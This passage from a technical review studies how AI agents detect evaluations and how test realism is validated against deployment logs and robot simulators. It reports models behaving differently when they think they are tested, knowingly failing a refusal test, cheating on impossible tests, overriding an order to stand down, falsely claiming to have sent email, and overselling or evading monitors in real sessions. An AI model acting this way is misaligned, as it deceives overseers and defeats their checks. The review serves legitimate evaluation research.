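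The second probe did much better, but it may have learned to recognise datasets. Its conversational test prompts were the opening turns of dialogues from one benchmark, and an opening turn may contain no sign of a test. The probe still labelled all of them correctly, which suggests that it detected something else they had in common. A stronger check would use conversational tests from a source outside the probe's training data.

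Heidari and colleagues partly avoided the format problem by matching the style and content of the two prompts in each of their 16 pairs. However, the MASK and WildChat prompts they used to test the probe differed in topic, style and length, which could explain some of the measured separation.

Probes are hard to validate because nobody knows which prompts a model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create these labels by training a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, while keeping the recognition out of its reasoning. They then used ten linear probes and two other kinds of internal measure to predict from the model's earlier activations whether the sign would appear. None consistently did better than chance.

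The sign may not be a reliable label in agent tests. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5.0% to 94.3%, but in a set of agentic misalignment tests it raised the share only from 0.2% to 0.4%. The model may have disbelieved the statement in those tests, or it may have failed to produce the sign while doing agent work. Either way, the experiment gives little evidence on whether probes would work on a long agent session.

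### Experiments that change the internal signal

Researchers can get more direct evidence about behaviour by altering the activations associated with being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use Python type hints (optional labels for the kinds of data in a program) in tests but not in deployment. When they suppressed the activations associated with testing, the model acted during tests as if it were deployed. This shows that a representation of testing can control behaviour, but the researchers had deliberately trained the model to link the two.

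Anthropic tried a similar intervention on a model without such training and found that inhibiting the representations of evaluation awareness led to "modest increases" in some forms of misaligned behaviour, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

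An intervention on activations may change more than the model's estimate of whether it is being tested, because the same activations could carry information about fictional settings or the need for caution. Strong interventions can also damage a model's output. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty responses. If misbehaviour rises after an intervention, comparing the result with that of equally strong random changes to the activations helps show whether the cause was specific to testing.

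Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the test's effect on its behavior. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) studied models trained to use type hints more often in test-like settings. They resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, but a 7.0% gap in type-hint use remained between test-like and deployment-like settings. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3%.

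Greater realism often has only a small effect on models without special training, and the effect can go in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which the compliance gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which verbalised awareness had limited effect on behaviour. By contrast, Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

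Whether greater realism makes a model more or less careful may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability than when it treated them as tests of its boundaries. A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases, found by analysing the model's activations, in which the model knowingly failed a refusal test because it thought the environment was fake. In its audits, Anthropic now separately scores harmful actions that a model takes after concluding its situation isn't real. Averaging these responses could hide large effects, because some models become more careful and others less careful.

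### Behaviour in more realistic audits

Kissane and colleagues checked whether their more realistic audits changed how often the target model cheated to make an impossible test pass. They found no significant change for Sonnet 4.5. For Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for frequent reward hacking, cheating rose slightly, but the error bars were wide.

These results do not rule out a substantial effect. Each version of the audit had 50 runs, so if about half ended in cheating, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two versions would be about 20 percentage points either way. The audits also remained recognisable as audits, since their win rate was still only about a third. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% confident about whether it is in a test, and their audits may never have produced that level of confidence.

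Ahlqvist and colleagues found larger changes. Two judges rated how concerning the target's behaviour was in each audit. After critique refinement, the average rating rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. In the earlier version of the experiment, it rose from 23% to 36% for Haiku 4.5 and from 10% to 18% for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers took the earlier results as a sign that those two models had misaligned tendencies that were less visible because of the models' awareness.

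Their later analysis suggests another explanation. They rated what the auditor had written and found that refinement had changed the scenarios in similar ways for the three targets they examined. The scenarios became more detailed and built up to the harmful opportunity more slowly. Users showed less harmful intent and put less pressure on the target. The audits also became longer, with the share that reached the 30-turn limit rising from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5.

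GPT-5.5's high ratings in the standard audits came largely from drastic actions under pressure. In one audit, it monitored emissions at a power station and found evidence that managers were misreporting them to the regulator. It alerted the regulator. A director then ordered it to stand down, but it sent a second alert because a false report was due within the hour. In the refined version, emissions were within the permitted limit, the plant manager was reachable and nobody ordered the model to stand down. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the authorised channel and left the decision to management. Across all its audits, the number with a high score for unprompted initiative fell from 13 to 5.

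Sonnet 4.6 was more vulnerable to harmful requests that looked routine. When a system prompt openly described a marketplace for illegal drugs, the model refused to help a buyer nine times. In the refined version, where the prompt resembled ordinary shop software and the user wrote like a customer, it searched for sellers and returned a ranked list before stopping itself a turn later. The number of Sonnet 4.6 audits that scored high for going along with a legitimate-looking request rose from 4 to 19. Opus 4.8 more often misreported its work, for example by claiming to have sent an email when it had no email tool. Longer audits gave it more chances to do so.

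GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned being tested even in the standard audits, so a drop in voiced suspicion is unlikely to explain its better behaviour. Audits that drifted from their original purpose don't explain it either, because its average rating on a ten-point scale (lower is better) fell by 0.43 across all audits and by 0.42 across those that stayed close to their instructions.

For all three models, the change in behaviour may have had little to do with recognising a test. A model can refuse an openly harmful request and still be fooled by a disguised one without having taken the first for a test. The same problem affects a finding from Gram, an auditing tool for Gemini agents, that Ahlqvist and colleagues cite. More realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced sabotage to near zero, but because both changed, the fall can't be credited to realism alone.

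### Varying the task and the environment separately

To find out which kind of realism affects behaviour, a tester could use a factorial design, which runs every combination of the conditions under study. The tester could write two versions of a task, one that sounds like a test and one that sounds like an ordinary request, and run each in both a crude simulation and a faithful one. The agent has to face the same decision in all four combinations. For example, each could include the same impossible coding test, the same instruction not to change it and the same deadline.

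Suppose that the agent cheats at these rates:

| | Crude environment | Faithful environment |
|---|---|---|
| Test-like task | 20% | 24% |
| Ordinary-sounding task | 30% | 46% |

A tester who made the environment and the task wording more realistic at the same time would see cheating rise from 20% to 46%, but couldn't tell how much each change contributed. Testing all four combinations shows that the faithful environment adds 4 percentage points when the task sounds like a test and 16 when it sounds ordinary, an average of 10. Rewording the task adds 10 points in the crude environment and 22 in the faithful one, an average of 16. The 12-point difference between the faithful environment's two effects is the interaction. It suggests that a faithful environment matters more when the task doesn't sound like a test.

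Estimating an interaction takes more runs than estimating an average effect. With 100 runs in each combination, the 95% margin is about ±9 points for the average effect of the environment and about ±18 points for the interaction. With 400 runs in each, the margin for the interaction falls to about ±9 points. The tester also needs several scenarios, since extra runs of one scenario can't show whether the result applies to others.

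Kissane and colleagues' shutdown experiment resembled this design, but they used it only to compare how realistic the audits looked. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) likewise found that the task's plausibility affected evaluation awareness more than the scenario's realism did. Neither result shows which change would affect behaviour more.

A factorial design still fails if rewording the task also makes the request gentler, or if a more realistic environment also makes cheating easier. Judges who don't know the experiment's purpose could rate each version for pressure, stakes and apparent harm, much as Ahlqvist and colleagues did after their audits. The tester could also vary pressure deliberately, which would double the number of combinations to eight. All targets should face the same prepared scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues' refined audits depended on each target's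 own feedback, which makes differences between models harder to interpret.

The tester should also measure awareness in every combination. If a more realistic environment changed behaviour but not the model's remarks about being tested or its detection rates, the more likely cause would be practical, such as a tool that now worked. If detection also fell, awareness would be a plausible but unproven cause. To test this directly, the tester could keep the scenario fixed, alter only the model's internal signal of being tested, and check whether behaviour shifted as it did when the environment became more realistic.

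## Comparing behaviour in test logs and deployment logs

Experiments that make a test more realistic show how the change affects an agent, but not whether the agent now behaves as it does in deployment. To check this, a tester has to compare transcripts from the test with transcripts from deployment. The tester doesn't need to know whether the model noticed the test, because any effect of noticing is included in the behaviour being compared. That behaviour also includes the effects of easier tasks, absent users and tools that never fail, so the tester then has to separate these effects from one another and from the effect of noticing.

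### Matching and measuring the runs

A comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose test runs and deployment sessions with the same type of task, model and scaffold.
2. Extract the same features from each run, such as its length, mix of tools, failed calls, retries, user interruptions and rule violations.
3. Compare the distribution of each feature in the two sets.
4. Read the runs that differ most and look for the cause.

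If the agents in the test and deployment logs ran with different settings, a tester could blame the test environment for a difference that comes from the settings. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 benchmark runs. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in a generic scaffold, but 92% in Claude Code. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to extra high increased its average run from 24 actions to 43. Behaviour also varies with the interface. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the agent had violated an explicit constraint in 49% of the breakdowns in command-line sessions and 32% of those in code editors.

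The same action also has different names in different scaffolds. Badertdinov and Golubev wrote a rule-based program that sorts tool calls into ten kinds of operation, so that reading a file counts the same whether the agent uses a shell command or a special tool. Where at least five of six language models agreed on the kind of operation, the program's label matched theirs 82% of the time. The match fell to 69% on whether a call created, edited or deleted a file, so finer distinctions are less reliable.

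Some differences between sets of logs arise by chance. To measure how often, Badertdinov and Golubev split repeated runs of the same configuration into two halves and compared six features, including run length and number of tests run. At least one feature differed significantly in 30.5% of the splits, so a single significant difference out of six is weak evidence of a real difference in behaviour. Three or more differed in only 0.8% of the splits. The researchers also compared different models that used the same scaffold and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Three or more features differed in 58 of 60 pairs, so similar success rates are poor evidence of similar behaviour.

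Run length also depends on how users divide their requests. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, compared SWE-Bench Pro with 4,782 sessions from JetBrains code editors, concentrating on the third of sessions with at least three user messages. Their alignment score covers session length (L), task type (T) and the transitions from one task type to the next (R):

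score = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3), where each S = 1 − JSD

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average information, in bits, that one observation gives about which of two equally likely sources it came from. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. SWE-Bench Pro scored 0 because every task arrives in a single message, which makes S_L 0. Splitting each task into three messages raised the score to 59.6, and adding questions about the code raised it to 77.8. Splitting also roughly doubled the agents' costs without consistently changing their success rates. If deployment sessions cost twice as much as test sessions, the difference might therefore come entirely from requests arriving in stages.

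### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 1,000 test runs and 1,000 deployment sessions, all of them bug fixes by the same model in the same scaffold. The counts below are invented.

| Runs with | Test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40 tool calls | 150 | 420 |
| At least one failed tool call | 350 | 650 |
| A failed call repeated unchanged | 70 | 195 |
| A user interruption | 0 | 90 |
| A rule violation | 29 | 54 |

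The test recorded zero interruptions because it has no user, so that figure can't be used to judge the agent. Repeated calls are almost three times as common in deployment, partly because more calls fail there. Among runs with a failure, the agent repeated a failed call in 20% of test runs and 30% of deployment sessions.

Rule violations occurred in 2.9% of test runs and 5.4% of deployment sessions, a difference of 2.5 percentage points with a 95% margin of about 1.7 points either way. Breaking the runs down by length explains much of it:

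| Rule violations | Test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with up to 40 calls | 17 of 850 (2.0%) | 12 of 580 (2.1%) |
| Runs with more than 40 calls | 12 of 150 (8.0%) | 42 of 420 (10.0%) |

If the test had the same mix of short and long runs as deployment, its violation rate would be 0.58 × 2% + 0.42 × 8% = 4.5%, and the gap would shrink to 0.9 points. However, this doesn't prove that long runs cause violations. A violation could also lengthen a run, for example if the user objects and has the agent make another 30 calls to undo it.

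Reading the transcripts can show which came first. Suppose the tester reads the 42 long deployment sessions with violations and finds that in 25 of them, the agent used someone else's credentials to continue after its login expired. Logins never expire in the test. The tester could add expiring logins, rerun the test and see whether violations rise.

### Reading transcripts to check a score

A long transcript can support many explanations, so Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for analysing logs. The tester should first choose which inference to check: that the score reflects the agent's ability, that the ability carries over to deployment, or that the agent does no harm on the way to a correct result. The choice determines which errors matter. A search for cases where an agent deleted a database should miss as few as possible, because a person can easily discard the false alarms.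 An estimate of how a behaviour affects success, however, has to limit both missed cases and false alarms.

Next, the tester should confirm that the logs contain enough information to judge the behaviour. For example, nobody can tell whether an agent cheated without seeing its full instructions. Third, the tester should write a rubric, a set of rules for labelling the behaviour, and compare the resulting labels with human ones on transcripts that weren't used to write it. Finally, the tester should compare how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, and make causal claims only if an experiment supports them.

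Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to the airline half of τ-bench, using runs by 13 models. Their measure, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would complete a task in all five attempts. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. They also used models to look for faults in the benchmark, then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

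Excluding the faulty tasks nearly doubled the average pass^5, from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The researchers treated low success as a sign that a task might be faulty, so the corrected average would be too high if they mistook some difficult tasks for faulty ones. But in a separate manual check, Amazon researchers reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks.

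The transcripts also showed a difference between two models with similar pass^5 scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kirgis and colleagues expect this difference to matter more in deployment, where they think such pressure is more common. They didn't compare the test with real customer conversations, so the size of the effect is unknown.

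### Misbehaviour in 8,600 real sessions

Researchers have directly estimated how often some kinds of misbehaviour occur in deployment. In August 2026, Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reported on about 5,000 SWE-chat sessions and 3,700 from the research lab's own use of coding agents. It covers two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means leading the user to believe that work is more complete or better verified than the evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission, for example by skipping a required review. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production.

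Claude Fable drafted a rubric for each behaviour from a description and examples, and the researchers revised it. They tried the rubrics on 100 random transcripts, checked the severe verdicts and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. Claude Opus 5 then served as the judge. For each severe verdict, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best case that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. This second review should reduce false alarms, but it can't recover cases the judge missed. Transluce doesn't report precision or recall for the final procedure.

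| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Monitor evasion was about 20 times as common in SWE-chat as in the deployment sample from Transluce's staff. A test that reproduced the SWE-chat rate would therefore greatly overestimate how often Transluce's staff encounter the behaviour. One person's sessions contained 41 of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, almost half the total. Without those cases, the SWE-chat rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%.

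That user's projects had detailed review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. The 1.9% therefore depends on both how often a session has a check and how often an agent severely evades one. If 40% of sessions had a check, the rate among those would be 4.75%. A tester whose scenarios all include a check should compare their results with that figure. Severe cases are harder to compare, because code in a sandbox can't reach real production. The tester could simulate a production system or compare cases of all severities.

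The study doesn't show whether any test predicts these rates, since it didn't include matched test runs. Other researchers could apply the published rubrics to test transcripts and compare the results with the study's deployment figures. Transluce warns against using its figures to rank models, because developers gave different models different tasks. It calls for realistic environments in which several agents can attempt the same tasks.

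### Judges that err differently on the two sources

A judge can make equal rates look different. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of test runs and 2% of deployment sessions. The judge catches 90% of violations in both, but it wrongly flags 1% of the clean test runs and 4% of the clean deployment sessions. It would report rates of 2.8% and 5.7%. A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them:

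true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (share of violations caught − false alarm rate)

For deployment, this gives (5.72% − 4%) / (90% − 4%) = 2%.

False alarms may well be more common in deployment logs, which often omit files and earlier decisions that would explain an action. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a second pass by a model discarded 46% of the 29,896 breakdowns extracted in the first pass. Some of the mistakes came from missing context, and others from the model applying its own idea of good conduct when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Two experts confirmed 93% of a sample of the remaining cases.

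Judges also raise false alarms on tests. When Kirgis and colleagues had models look for faulty τ-bench tasks, GPT-5 found 92% of the faulty tasks that people had identified by hand, but a third of the tasks it flagged were not faulty. Testers therefore need hand-labelled samples from both test and deployment logs, preferably labelled by people who don't know which source each transcript came from.

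### A realism measure from driving simulators

Like a simulated user, a test environment can match deployment on average but be wrong in individual situations. Developers of self-driving cars face this problem when they simulate other road users. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that scores simulations by how probable they make the real behaviour. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and submit 32 simulated versions of the next 8 seconds.

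The organisers measure nine features, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. For a feature that varies over time, they make a histogram of the simulated values and look up the share of values in the bin that contains the real one. If p₁ to p_T are these shares at the T time steps, the score for the feature is

m = exp((log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

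The score is the geometric mean of the shares. Suppose half of a car's simulated speeds are below 5 metres per second and a quarter are between 5 and 10. If the real car travels at 3 and then 7 metres per second, its score over those two steps is √(0.5 × 0.25) = 0.35. The final score is a weighted average over features and scenes that gives collisions and road departures double weight.

The method treats time steps as independent, so a simulated driver can brake slightly earlier or later than the real one without a large penalty. As a result, even 32 exact copies of the real future score only 0.722. The best competition entry scored 0.645, and a simulation in which everyone kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287. Montali and colleagues also note that a low collision rate isn't evidence of realism, because cars that never move would have no collisions.

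To apply this to agents, a tester could cut off a real coding session at a user message and have the same model continue it 32 times in the simulated environment. Suppose 4 of the continuations use up to 10 tool calls, 16 use 11 to 20, 10 use 21 to 40, and 2 use more. If the real continuation used 27 calls, it falls in the same range as 10 of the 32 simulated ones, so its score for run length is 10/32 = 0.31. The tester would repeat this for other features, such as failed calls and file edits, across many sessions.

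A bad simulator can score higher than a perfect one on a simple average of these probabilities. Suppose that, from the same starting point, 70% of real continuations are short and 30% are long. A perfect simulator would average 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while one that produced only short runs would average 0.70. The tester can detect this problem by also scoring each simulated run against the other 31 simulated runs. For the simulator that produced only short runs, the simulated runs would average 1 and the real runs 0.70, whereas for the perfect simulator both averages would be about 0.58.

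Other problems arise because agents differ from cars. An agent's actions are text, which has no natural bins. If the tester counts file deletions, removing an old log counts the same as removing the whole project. Driving scenes all last 8 seconds, but one agent run may have 3 calls and another 300. Averaging over steps would hide a run that stopped far too soon, so run length has to be a separate feature. Treating steps as independent also discards their order, which matters if an agent should run the tests after its last edit. Counting pairs of consecutive actions would recover some of that order.

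### Private logs and unrepresentative donors

Kirgis and colleagues recommend opening companies' private logs to outside scrutiny by removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. A company could also extract the features itself and publish only the counts. Slinko and colleagues did something similar by analysing only the users' messages and reporting aggregate figures. Publishing only totals protects privacy, but outsiders can't check a surprising count by reading the underlying transcripts.

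Developers consented to donate their sessions to SWE-chat, but they aren't typical users, and about 16% of the sessions come from the code repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The dataset also leaves out failed sessions that developers never saved. The average success rating is 73.2 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues estimate that the true average would be 65.9 if a tenth of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have been rated 0. The researchers remove names and passwords before release, which could hide evidence that an agent leaked them.

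Results from a collection of logs can change as it grows. Between April and September 2026, SWE-chat expanded from 205 repositories to 707, and the share of agent-written code that developers kept in their saved work rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. A test matched to the April figure would have needed revision by September.

### When a behaviour never appears

A behaviour that never appears in a test can still occur in deployment. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives pn = 3.0, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. With no cases in 300 runs, the upper bound is about 1%. If Transluce's 0.0% means none of its 3,671 sessions contained severe monitor evasion, the upper bound on the rate for that kind of use is 0.08%.

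The bound assumes the judge catches every case. If it catches only 70%, the bound rises to 3/(0.7n), or 1.4% for 300 runs. The runs also have to be independent samples of the use in question. Running ten scenarios thirty times each provides weaker evidence than running 300 different tasks, because it would miss any behaviour that occurs only in other scenarios.

OpenAI found one misbehaviour at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 conversations. Testers would need about 8,500 runs without a case to rule out a rate that high. Slinko and colleagues recommend separate stress tests for requests that are rare but dangerous, such as destructive commands. These tests measure how an agent responds to such a request, not how often users make one.

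## What robotics uses to check a simulator against the real world

Robotics researchers also rely on simulation, because trials on real machines are slow and can break things. A program called a policy controls the robot, turning camera images, other sensor readings and sometimes a written instruction into movements. To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies on the same tasks in simulation and on a physical robot, from matching starting positions, and compare the scores. This method is called paired evaluation. A robotics lab can set up both halves of each pair, whereas someone comparing agent logs has to find test runs and deployment sessions that are already similar.

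### The sim-to-real correlation coefficient

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, argued that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by whether the policies that do better in it also do better on a real robot, not by how realistic it looks. They placed cardboard obstacles in a room in three arrangements, scanned each arrangement in 3D, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. A small wheeled robot had to drive to a given point and stop within 20 centimetres of it. Each of nine policies drove five routes three times in each arrangement, both in the room and in the simulator. This made 810 runs, and the 405 in the room took 40.5 hours.

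Each policy i then has a simulated score s_i and a real score r_i. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between them:

SRCC = Σ (s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √(Σ (s_i − s̄)² × Σ (r_i − r̄)²)

Here s̄ and r̄ are the average scores. The coefficient is 1 if plotting the policies' real scores against their simulated scores gives a rising straight line, and about 0 if the two have no linear relation. It compares only each policy's overall results, unlike the Waymo measure, which scores how probable a simulation makes individual real events.

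The researchers began with settings close to those of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation. The correlation coefficient between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while real success rates varied widely. The coefficient was 0.603 for a second score, which also rewards short routes, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

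One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, whereas the real robot stopped. Some policies had learned to exploit this by pushing into obstacles and cutting corners through space that a real robot couldn't enter. Sliding also inflated the scores of policies that had trained without it. One of them scored 0.69 for short routes with sliding and 0.42 without it, compared with 0.44 on the real robot.

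Kadian and colleagues then tried every combination of sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the coefficient from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the route score, and reduced the wrongly ordered pairs from 9 to 5. Real robots don't move exactly as commanded, and the researchers suspect that adding random error didn't help because their model of the error didn't match the real robot's.

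The improved figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same nine policies to choose the settings and to score them. Nine policies also give an imprecise estimate. If they are a random sample, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.875 runs from 0.50 to 0.97. But the sliding flaw has a clear physical explanation, so chance is unlikely to account for the whole improvement.

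### Mean maximum rank violation

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in using Pearson correlation to assess a simulator. If the relation between simulated and real scores is curved, the correlation is lower even when the simulator ranks every policy correctly. The correlation is also unstable when all the policies perform about equally well, because small chance differences then determine the result. Spearman's rank correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks, avoids the first problem. But swapping two nearly equal policies lowers it as much as swapping a good policy with a bad one.

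Their alternative is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For policies i and j with real scores R_i and R_j:

violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/N) × Σ_i (largest violation(i, j) over all j)

For each of the N policies, the tester finds the wrongly ordered pair with the largest difference in real scores, then averages those differences over all the policies. Lower is better, and 0 means that every pair is in the right order. Suppose two simulators each score four policies:

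| Policy | Real score | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Simulator A swaps the ranks of policies 2 and 3, whose real scores differ by 0.02, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0)/4 = 0.01. Simulator B swaps the ranks of policies 1 and 2, whose real scores differ by 0.20, so its MMRV is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.10. The rank correlation is 0.8 for both. A developer using simulator A would still choose the best policy, but one using simulator B would choose a policy that succeeds 20 percentage points less often.

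MMRV limits how much real-world performance such a choice can lose. If the policy ranked first in simulation isn't really the best, the simulator must have ordered it and the best policy wrongly. Each of these two policies then has a violation at least as large as the difference in their real-world performance, so together they add at least twice that difference to the sum. If no policies are tied, the loss from choosing the top-ranked policy is therefore at most N × MMRV / 2. For simulator B, this is 4 × 0.10 / 2 = 0.20, which equals the loss in the example.

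A high Pearson correlation gives much less protection against choosing the wrong policy. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) collected published checks of simulators from eleven papers and calculated how much real success each correlation could still allow a user to lose by choosing the simulator's top policy. One benchmark had a correlation of 0.971 over four policies, which allows a loss of about 30 percentage points. For example, the policies might really succeed 100%, 70%, 0% and 0% of the time, while the simulator gives 85%, 86%, 0% and 0%. The correlation is 0.97 because the simulator separates the two working policies from the two useless ones, but it ranks the 70% policy above the 100% one, so choosing its top policy loses 30 points.

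Neither the correlation nor MMRV measures whether the simulated scores are close to the real ones. A simulator whose scores were all half the real ones would still have a perfect correlation and an MMRV of 0.

### A simulator that isn't an exact replica

Li, Hsu and colleagues applied both measures to SIMPLER, their set of simulated environments for robot arms. Measuring the weight, friction and appearance of every object would have taken too long, so they aimed for enough realism to predict which policies would do better. They pasted photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects, matched the colours of the objects and the robot arm, and adjusted the arm's controls until it followed recorded movements.

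The researchers tested six policies on picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. The average MMRV was 0.056 and the average correlation was 0.924. Ranking the policies by how well they predicted recorded human demonstrations, a common shortcut, gave an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308. However, three of the six policies were the same model at the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. This made good results easier to get, because even a crude simulator could probably distinguish the first from the last.

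Making only part of a scene more realistic sometimes made the predictions worse. In a smaller drawer test with three policies, the MMRV was 0.087 without visual matching. It rose to 0.142 with a photographic background and a matched drawer, then fell to 0.050 when the researchers also matched the robot arm. They suspect that policies do badly when parts of a scene don't fit together, but with only three policies, a single changed ranking can cause a jump of this size.

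The simulator also predicted a result that the researchers hadn't yet measured. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded in simulation when the robot arm had the wrong colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the matched versions. RT-1-X, another policy, was less sensitive to the arm's colours. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again fell more than RT-1-X's. This is more convincing than a correlation calculated after tuning, since the simulated result came first.

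### Results from 2026

Many recent simulators use a video model trained on recordings of robots, instead of calculating physics, to generate the camera images that would follow each movement. The policy uses these images to choose its next movement, and the video model continues from there. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started such a simulator from the first images of real trials on RoboArena, a shared benchmark for robots in different laboratories. A second model, GPT-4o, graded each of the 4,186 simulated runs from 0 to 5. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also uses a video model, but feeds it a fixed sequence of movements for each trial, so the policy never reacts to the generated images.

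Other researchers still simulate physics. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds the simulated scene from a single video of the real one. *DREAM* (2026) tests policies in a reconstruction of the robot's own workspace. Two other papers check existing simulators instead of proposing new ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on the same nine tabletop tasks, and *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compares a simulated leaderboard with a real one.

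| Study | Policies | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 0.989 | 0.970 | – |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 0.983 | – | 0.002 |
| Ranawaka and colleagues, average of 7 tasks | 3 or 5 per task | 0.911 | – | 0.018 |
| *DREAM*, two tasks | 3 | 0.98 and 0.99 | – | 0.000 |
| *A Practical Recipe*, best simulator | 5 | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| *A Practical Recipe*, worst simulator | 5 | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |
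| *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* | 9 | – | 0.18 to 0.58 | – |

The four strongest results each come from a simulator's own developers, and the weakest come from the two papers that checked existing simulators. SIMPLER, whose developers had reported a correlation of 0.924, was the worst simulator in *A Practical Recipe*. *A Practical Recipe* used different policies, tasks and a different robot, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a simulator validated on one set of policies may need checking again for another.

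How well simulated results match real ones also depends on whether the policies are first trained briefly on simulated data. *PolaRiS* (2025) compared its simulated scenes with 20 real trials per policy in each of six environments and found better agreement after such training. Ranawaka and colleagues ran PolaRiS without this training and got an average correlation more than 0.59 lower than for their own system. In *A Practical Recipe*, training on ten simulated demonstrations per task raised the best simulator's rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. With twenty demonstrations, the simulator became worse at predicting which changes to a task would hurt each policy, apparently because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated scenes.

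*A Practical Recipe* also tests whether policies fail for the same reasons in simulation as on the real robot. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes of layout, while new lighting and reworded instructions had less effect. The simulator that ranked policies most accurately reproduced most of this pattern. In another simulator, changes of layout hurt performance most by far, so a developer who relied on it would have worked on layout when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem.

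Learned simulators can also show success where there should be failure. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a standard video model often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp, which inflated the scores of weak policies. An improved version cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot. Long and colleagues' simulated household game made the same kind of error when it accepted a command that the real game didn't support.

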